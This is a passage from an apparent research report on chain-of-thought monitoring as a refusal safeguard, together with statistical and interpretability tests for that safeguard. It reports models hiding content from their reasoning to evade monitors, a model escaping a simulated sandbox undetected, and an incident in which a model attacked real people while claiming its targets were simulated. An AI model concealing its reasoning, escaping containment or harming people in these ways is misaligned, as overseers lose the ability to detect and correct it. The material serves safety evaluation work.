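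Short stretches of thinking also contain less evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. An agent might decide on a plan early and later think only about the next command, so a gate that saw only the latest stretch would miss the command's purpose. The gate also needs the earlier traces, the actions and the user's instructions. Even with that context, monitoring an agent depends on the links from internal computation to trace, from trace to action and from action to monitor, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that each link has its own limits.

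An outside check also has to be running to catch anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an incident of unsanctioned activity by OpenAI agents involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

### When the trace lacks the evidence

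Even a perfect reader can't find evidence that isn't in the trace. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) was an early demonstration of this. Researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The traces often didn't mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the 2026 study of hints described earlier, reports more favourable results for traces. When a hint influenced the model, someone reading both the trace and the answer could detect that influence in about 88 per cent of cases, often only from the trace. However, a misleading hint in a test question is very different from a harmful request, and a model may be more or less open about why it complied with a harmful request than about a hint's influence.

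A gate can block a harmful answer when the trace openly refuses the request, but not when the trace looks innocent. If the trace on the bank email ends with a decision to decline, the gate can enforce that decision even if the model goes on to write the email. But if the user asks for a notice telling customers to confirm their account details, the model may take this for routine customer service. The trace would then contain no refusal and no harmful plan, so the gate would release a message that a fraudster could use. The gate in the earlier invented example had the same limit, since it removed every override but none of the misses.

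A trace can look innocent because the model misunderstood the request, its decision didn't depend on anything it wrote, or it left out the incriminating part. The gate can't distinguish these cases. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. In such cases the action or answer may look normal too, leaving the monitor with no other evidence.

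### Thinking without a trace and controlling what it contains

Two abilities could make innocent-looking traces more common. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down has less need to reveal its reasoning, and a model that can control its trace could leave things out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) uses these abilities as indirect measures of how hard models are to monitor. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

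Models' ability to work without a trace has grown quickly. Researchers measure it by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. AISI's mathematics tests, described earlier, showed a large jump with GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

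OpenAI links the ability to reason without a trace to the base model's perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text before any training in conversation or reasoning. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. Lower perplexity improved reasoning without a trace, and so did some changes in architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, a developer can unintentionally make traces less necessary just by building a better base model.

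In March 2026, models seemed to have reassuringly little control over their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding a certain word, and a model's controllability score was the share of its traces that complied. No frontier model scored above 15.4 per cent, and the lowest scored 0.1 per cent. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper on the same test, gives the example of reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed this kind of instruction only 5 per cent of the time.

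The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. Longer thinking reduced their control over their traces. But OpenAI could not explain why this control was low and warned that it might not stay low. A month later, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that fine-tuning on one set of such instructions raised compliance on OpenAI's test by 5.9 per cent on average.

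By autumn, controllability had risen from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in GPT-6 Astra for traces of the same length, according to the news site Forkast. These scores may not be comparable with those from March, but they can be compared with each other, and shorter traces can't explain the rise because the lengths were matched. The role of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the March study, controllability fell more than tenfold while one small model trained on mathematics, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. The effect presumably depends on what the training rewards.

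Astra could avoid detection when instructed to. Forkast reports that a trace monitor caught under 11 per cent of its misbehaviour in that test, down from nearly 100 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI points out that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

AISI's findings from December 2026 point the same way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models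 monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Neither proxy measures monitorability itself. A model that can hide its reasoning may have no incentive to, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the link between higher controllability and lower monitorability as an open question. The paper distinguishes instructions to add something to a trace from instructions to suppress something. Suppression is the greater concern for a gate because adding a phrase leaves the existing evidence in place.

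The two trends also matter less for refusals than for complex agent tasks. Models could always decide whether to write a phishing email without a long trace, so better unwritten reasoning changes little for refusals, and a model that refuses openly isn't hiding anything. The larger risk is that the outside check will miss harmful plans, particularly in agents with an incentive to conceal them.

### Hard tasks, other signals and imperfect checks

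Harder tasks may still force models to write their reasoning down. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. AISI's finding about very long traces supports this. But as models become able to do longer tasks without a trace, fewer harmful tasks will be hard enough to require one.

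*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* found that a trace may not reveal what matters even when the model needs the trace, although the study covered only harmless behaviours and models of up to 31 billion parameters. The paper notes that a model could get a perfect score on the study's measure by naming every possible factor as an influence. A gate would also struggle with traces that mentioned every possible concern, because nearly all of them would contain something to flag.

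Monitors can watch actions as well as traces, but models can sometimes evade this check too. 凤凰网 describes an AISI test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The monitor was given their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

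The test doesn't show how many of the 45 per cent a trace reader would have caught, but it does show why developers can't rely on actions as a substitute for traces. Activations are another source of evidence, and they don't depend on what the model writes. Probes that read them have the usual drawbacks, though, and one trained on ordinary refusals might not detect a concealed plan.

An imperfect check can still be useful. If one trace in 100 is unsafe, as before, and the check has the error rates of the best guardrail in TRACE, a flag raises the probability that a trace is unsafe from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Without a flag, the probability falls to about 0.16 per cent, or one in 600. A flag alone would be weak grounds for blocking an answer, but it could justify a second check that would take too many resources to run on every trace. The second check helps less if it tends to make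 the same mistakes as the first.

Industry and academic researchers generally give trace monitoring this role. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes it as a complement to other methods, not a replacement, and Korbak and colleagues recommend using it alongside existing safety measures. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the reasoning text as one of the things a monitor should review, along with the agent's actions.

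Outsiders have little basis for judging how much a particular gate adds. Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures by developers: access to traces for qualified outsiders along with architectural details, how readable the traces are, how faithfully they reflect the model's computation, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much better the monitor does with the trace than with actions alone. They examined disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. Each item had been disclosed by at least one company, but no company had disclosed all five, and most published results came from private tests that outsiders would find hard to repeat.

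## Tests that would show the boundary works as a safeguard

A developer who wants to rely on the boundary needs separate evidence for detection, carry-over, causation and enforcement. Some tests use only the model's text, while others require access to its hidden states. Researchers have run several of these tests at least in part, mostly on small open models and often on tasks other than refusal.

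### Counting overrides

To test whether the trace's position carries over to the answer, the developer gives the model harmful requests and has a judge label the position each trace ends with. A second judge labels the answers without seeing the traces. Finding several answers that comply after the trace refuses, among a few hundred refusing traces, would refute the claim that the boundary is reliable, while finding none among several thousand would support it.

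The same responses also measure detection. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless requests too, including some that sound alarming. Ri and colleagues used 2,885 harmless requests in their tests of safety methods. A developer planning a gate should also count how many harmless requests lead to a refusal in the trace.

Published data on gpt-oss-20B nearly provide an override count. On StrongReject, as noted earlier, the model had no overrides, and in Zhou and colleagues' results about 310 of its 313 traces contained a refusing sentence. On SafeChain, 416 of 500 traces contained a refusing sentence, and 29 responses had contradictory labels. The paper doesn't report how many of those 29 were overrides, so the override rate on SafeChain could be anywhere from zero to 7 per cent.

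### How many clean cases are enough

A test with no overrides doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true override rate is *o* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* refusing traces is (1 − *o*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-o)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad o\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this bound to a service whose model writes ten million refusing traces a day.

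| Refusing traces tested, no overrides | Upper bound on the override rate | Unsafe answers a day the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 310 | about 1% | about 97,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, but the test can't establish that. One override among 3,000 refusing traces would raise the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

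The count *n* includes only refusing traces, so the developer usually needs more than *n* harmful requests. If 57 per cent of traces refuse, as in the Qwen3 8B distillation on SafeChain, collecting 3,000 refusing traces takes about 5,300 requests.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the developer draws 30 responses to each of 100 requests and gets 3,000 refusing traces. If outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, those traces carry about as much information as

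$$\frac{3000}{1+(30-1)\times0.5}\approx194$$

independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.5 per cent. Many different requests with one response each give a tighter bound for the same computation.

### How judge errors swamp a rare event

Suppose the true override rate is 0.1 per cent and the judge wrongly labels 1 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. Among 3,000 refusing traces, the judge would flag about 3 real overrides and 30 safe answers. The measured rate would be 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true rate. For a model with no overrides, the judge would still flag about 30 answers. That number would typically vary by five or six by chance, so the test could hardly distinguish the two models.

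Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve this, because the developer would have to know their rate precisely. If people check 1,000 safe answers and find 10 false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. That range is about 1.3 percentage points wide, 13 times the override rate the test is meant to measure.

A better remedy is for people to read every flagged response, of which there are only 33 here. They also need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones, because judges miss some overrides. The scanner in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* found 75 per cent of the reversals (answers that contradict the conclusion of the reasoning) in its small validation set. If a judge finds three quarters of overrides and flags none in *n* traces, the upper bound on the override rate is 4/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

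Many judges have error rates above 1 per cent. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic methods with human labels on 50 responses from a reasoning model. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognised only 36 per cent of the refusals. A Llama Guard safety classifier recognised 84 per cent of them and correctly labelled 88 per cent of the non-refusals.

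The TRACE benchmark of Wu and colleagues includes cases where Qwen3-8B refuses after an unsafe trace, and it could serve as a first check on a judge. Before that, people would have to label whether each trace ends in a refusal.

### Ordinary requests and deliberate pressure

The 3/*n* bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test, whereas an attacker searches for requests that make the safeguard fail. Suppose one wording in a million produces an override every time. A test with 3,000 ordinary requests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the Qwen3 8B distillation's share of contradictory responses on StrongReject rose from 2.6 to 33.2 per cent under deliberate attack. A claim about attacks therefore needs its own test, which covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

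### Redrawing answers and exchanging traces

Counting overrides with one answer per trace can miss a trace that usually leads to a refusal but occasionally doesn't. Sampling several answers from the same trace exposes such cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this kind of test, described earlier, but their judge never read the traces. The same design would measure overrides directly if each trace were labeled with its conclusion.

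Developers can test whether the trace affects the answer by swapping traces between runs. The developer picks a request that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, takes a refusing trace from one run and a helping trace from another, and swaps them. If the answer depends on the trace, the swap should change the answer. If the model refuses equally often after both traces, the trace isn't controlling whether it refuses.

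When two runs have the same prompt, swapping their whole traces is the same as resampling an answer after each trace, because the model computes its answer from the prompt and the trace alone. The swap is more informative when the prompts differ slightly, for example when the model usually refuses one wording of a request and usually answers another. The invented figures below show the share of answers that are refusals.

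| Wording of the request | After a refusing trace | After a helping trace |
|---|---|---|
| Usually refused | 99% | 60% |
| Usually answered | 92% | 3% |

Changing the trace shifts the refusal rate by 64 percentage points on average, and changing the wording shifts it by 32. For a checkpoint, the most important figure is the refusal rate when the trace refuses but the wording favours compliance. That rate is 92 per cent, so 8 per cent of answers comply despite the refusing trace.

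In the nearest published experiment on refusal, Yang, Meier and colleagues altered the hidden states of the 8B Llama distillation of R1 to make it more willing to help with 100 requests it normally refuses. The altered model complied with 70 per cent of the requests when it had no trace, and with 39 per cent when given the traces from its original refusals. Those traces prevented some unsafe answers but far from all. When the researchers gave the unaltered model traces that the altered one had written, the unaltered model complied with 48 per cent. The trace thus influenced the answer in both directions but did not determine it. The experiment tested only one small model, with one answer per request, and the model might never write some of those traces in ordinary use.

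In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave the 14B distillation 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and chose traces that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of each trace after the same question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. A trace can therefore carry an influence without disclosing it.

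The same study shows why an exchange should use the model's own traces. In tests of whether models would use blackmail, inserting sentences written by people, by other models or by the same model in another context had little effect on the final decision. Sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects. A refusal written by a person might therefore fail to change an answer just because the model wouldn't have written it.

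### Removing or scrambling the trace

If a model refuses less often without a trace, the trace contributes to its refusals. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome didn't change for most requests in the comparison described earlier, but that doesn't rule out a contribution.

The developer also has to check that the reasoning is actually gone. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a thinking block briefly stating that thinking was over suppressed reasoning in R1 models better than an empty block did. Deleting a single sentence is even less conclusive, since Macar and colleagues found that models often restate the deleted idea later.

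Other studies have cut or corrupted traces on reasoning tasks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine models and seven benchmarks. The models often kept writing as if they were deliberating after their answer had settled, and much of that text did not affect the answer.

An answer may depend on the presence of a trace without depending on its content. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a model that solved 82 per cent of school mathematics problems although every trace it wrote belonged to a different problem. A test of refusals therefore needs a scrambled trace, made by putting the original's sentences in random order. If the model refuses as often after the scrambled trace as after the original, the order of the argument doesn't matter, and a few refusing words may be enough. A trace of the same length on an unrelated subject would show whether even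 those words are necessary.

### Languages, conversations and agent tasks

Results from single requests in English may not apply in other settings, so the developer should repeat the override count, with a separate sample, in every setting the safeguard is meant to cover. For a bound of 0.1 per cent in each of ten languages, the developer needs 3,000 clean refusing traces per language, or 30,000 in all. People also have to check the judge in each language, because it may detect refusals in one language and miss them in another.

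In a long conversation, a model may refuse at first and comply several turns later, after software has removed the trace that explained the refusal. A test should follow the whole conversation and count it as one case, because the turns aren't independent. Ri and colleagues say their study doesn't cover conversations with several turns.

With agents, the unsafe outcome can be a tool call. The developer gives the agent simulated tools and counts an override whenever the agent decides against an action in its trace but takes it anyway. The test has to include tools that the agent can use while it is still thinking. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* ran one agent task on three models and found no inconsistency. Zero in three is compatible with a true inconsistency rate of up to 63 per cent.

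### When the model suspects a test

A model that behaves better when a request looks like a test will make the safeguard look stronger than it is. The developer can check for this by presenting the same harmful request in a form that looks like a standard safety test and in a realistic working context, then comparing the override rates. A higher rate in the realistic context would refute any claim about the safeguard based on the standard test. Sorting traces by whether they mention a test also helps, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its trace.

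*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at AISI in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

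The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. An unsafe answer therefore still belongs in an override count if the trace mentions a test. A safe answer after such a trace is weaker evidence, because suspicion of a test may have caused the refusal.

### What a probe can and can't show

If a probe predicts refusals from a hidden state, the state contains information about the refusal, but the model may not use that information. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state both rise before a refusal, but the later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first number would predict refusals, yet changing that number would have no effect on the answer. Only an intervention, which changes part of the computation and leaves the rest alone, can show which number affects the answer.

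Probes are still useful for deciding where to intervene, and a gate can use one as a warning. A credible probe test includes several controls:

- Train the probe at every position where it will be used, which the refusal probe described earlier was not.
- Train a second classifier on the visible text alone. If it does equally well, the hidden state adds nothing. Ri and colleagues ran this control, and their text classifier stayed near chance.
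- Shuffle the labels and train again. The probe may fit the random labels, but it should then fail on new examples. Weng and colleagues ran this control for their probes of harmfulness, and the scores stayed near chance.
- Test harmful and harmless requests separately. In Ri and colleagues' results, the probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97 with both kinds pooled but 0.84 to 0.95 within each kind, probably because a pooled probe also gets credit for detecting harmful subject matter.

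A probe meant to catch overrides also has few examples to learn from. If one refusing trace in 1,000 leads to an unsafe answer, the developer needs about 100,000 refusing traces to collect 100 overrides. A probe trained on ordinary refusals and ordinary compliance may not recognise overrides.

### Copying activations at the closing tokens

Copying activations from one run to another can show whether the hidden states at the boundary affect the answer. The developer finds a request that the model refuses in one run and answers in another. The test then has four steps:

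1. Save the hidden states at the closing tokens of the refusing run.
2. Replay the complying run up to the same tokens.
3. Replace its hidden states there with the saved ones, in one layer or a few.
4. Let the model write its answer, and repeat the test in the opposite direction.

Both runs respond to the same request, so the copied states can't change the answer merely by introducing a different subject. The effect is usually expressed as a share of the difference between the two runs. If *L* is the log of the odds that the answer starts with a refusal:

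$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{complying}}}{L_{\text{refusing}}-L_{\text{complying}}}$$

If *L* is −2 in the complying run, 3 in the refusing run and 1 after copying, the recovery is 3/5, or 60 per cent. A high recovery means the states at the closing tokens strongly affect how the answer begins. If copying states from a complying run also makes the model comply after a refusing trace, the trace's written conclusion doesn't guarantee that the answer will follow it.

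Published experiments cover related cases. In the experiment described earlier, Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs just before the answer, but from harmful requests to harmless ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a recovery score of this kind, also between harmful and harmless requests, and removed the thinking block to classify the answers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) measured how often copied activations triggered a refusal, using 160 pairs of requests and two 3-billion-parameter chat models without a thinking stage.

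A low recovery wouldn't prove that the trace is irrelevant, because influence can be spread over many tokens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) copied activations at two sets of influential tokens at once and recovered only 16 per cent of a prompt's effect in Gemma-4-E4B and 19 per cent in a Qwen3 8B distillation. Zhang and colleagues found that answers attend very little to the thinking tags themselves, so states at the closing tokens may affect the first word of the answer more than the rest.

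The test also needs controls. Copying activations from another complying run, or inserting random ones, should leave the answer much the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tested random activations on 32 mathematics problems, and they did not reproduce the improvement from real activations.

### Blocking the answer's attention to the trace

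High attention to the trace doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Blocking that attention is a stronger test. Attention converts a score *s* for each earlier token into a weight:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Setting the attention scores of all trace tokens to minus infinity makes their weights zero, so the answer tokens can't attend to them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) did this in every layer and head, but its models reason in hidden states and its tasks were unrelated to refusal. It also blocked every position but one to test which single position was enough.

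To test refusals, the developer would take traces in which the model decides to refuse, block the answer's access to them and see whether the model still refuses. If refusals fall sharply, the answer was using the trace. If they don't, information from the trace may still be reaching the answer through the closing tokens, which are processed with access to the trace and remain accessible to the answer, so the developer has to block that route too. In a model such as Qwen3.8-27B, blocking access in the full-attention layers would still let information through the linear-attention layers.

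*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how hard a route can be to find. It tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication and found that adding meaningless filler tokens improved accuracy. Blocking the filler tokens from attending to any earlier text did not remove the benefit, and the study found no single dominant route.

Blocking the trace also raises the remaining attention weights, because they must still add up to 100 per cent. If the trace had 50 per cent of the weight, the prompt 30 and the answer so far 20, blocking the trace would raise the other two to 60 and 40. Doubling the prompt's weight could change the answer by itself. A shuffled trace is a useful comparison here too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared an attention measure on real and shuffled traces, and counted a difference of at least 7 percentage points as evidence that a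 model was processing the content. DeepSeek-R1 showed differences of 7 to 19 points, while Qwen3-0.6B showed 0 to 6.

### Suppressing heads and repeating the test

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reduced harmful answers by suppressing selected attention heads. To show that those particular heads matter, the developer compares them with random ones. With 31 candidate heads, for example, the developer also suppresses 99 random sets of 31 from the same layers. If the candidates were no different from random heads, they would have a 1 in 100 chance of raising refusals more than every random set. The developer should choose the candidates on one set of requests and test them on another.

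The altered model must also still work. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal signal from the hidden states of four reasoning models, scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent. A suppression test should therefore report reasoning scores and over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

Finally, the developer repeats the method, unchanged, on models that played no part in designing it. Several distillations of R1 don't count as independent replications, since they learned from the same teacher. Taylor and colleagues found a decline in monitorability, so each new model also needs its own tests.

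### Testing the gate

A developer can test enforcement without waiting for a real override. The developer gives the gate traces that contain a refusal, each paired with marked harmless text in place of an unsafe answer, and checks whether any of the marked text gets out. The test cases should include ambiguous refusals from real traces, missing delimiters, empty traces and tool calls that come before the final answer. The developer should also run the test with the checker switched off, to see whether the software holds answers or releases them by default.

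This test can support a much lower rate than an override count alone. If 3,000 refusing traces produce no overrides and the gate stops all 3,000 planted overrides, each failure rate has an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. If the planted cases resemble real overrides, at most about one refusing trace in a million would lead to an unsafe answer reaching the user. For the service with ten million refusing traces a day, that is at most about 10 unsafe answers a day, compared with up to 10,000 without the gate. These figures don't include misses.

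### What each result would justify

| Condition | Tests | Claim that a pass would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Count refusing traces on harmful and harmless requests, in every language and setting the safeguard covers | The model reaches a refusal on at least a stated share of similar harmful requests, with a stated level of over-refusal |
| Carry-over | Count overrides among independent refusing traces, with people checking the flags; redraw answers; compare obvious tests with realistic settings | In ordinary use that resembles the test, unsafe answers follow refusing traces no more often than a stated rate |
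| Causation, from the text | Exchange the model's own traces; remove them; scramble them | For requests whose outcome varies, the trace's content changes whether the model refuses |
| Causation, inside the model | Use controlled probes to choose locations; copy activations; block attention; suppress candidate and random heads; repeat on unseen models | The tested hidden states or pathways affect refusal in the tested models (a probe alone shows only that information is present) |
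| Enforcement | Plant overrides, missing delimiters and early tool calls; switch the checker off | The gate stops at least a stated share of failures like the planted ones |
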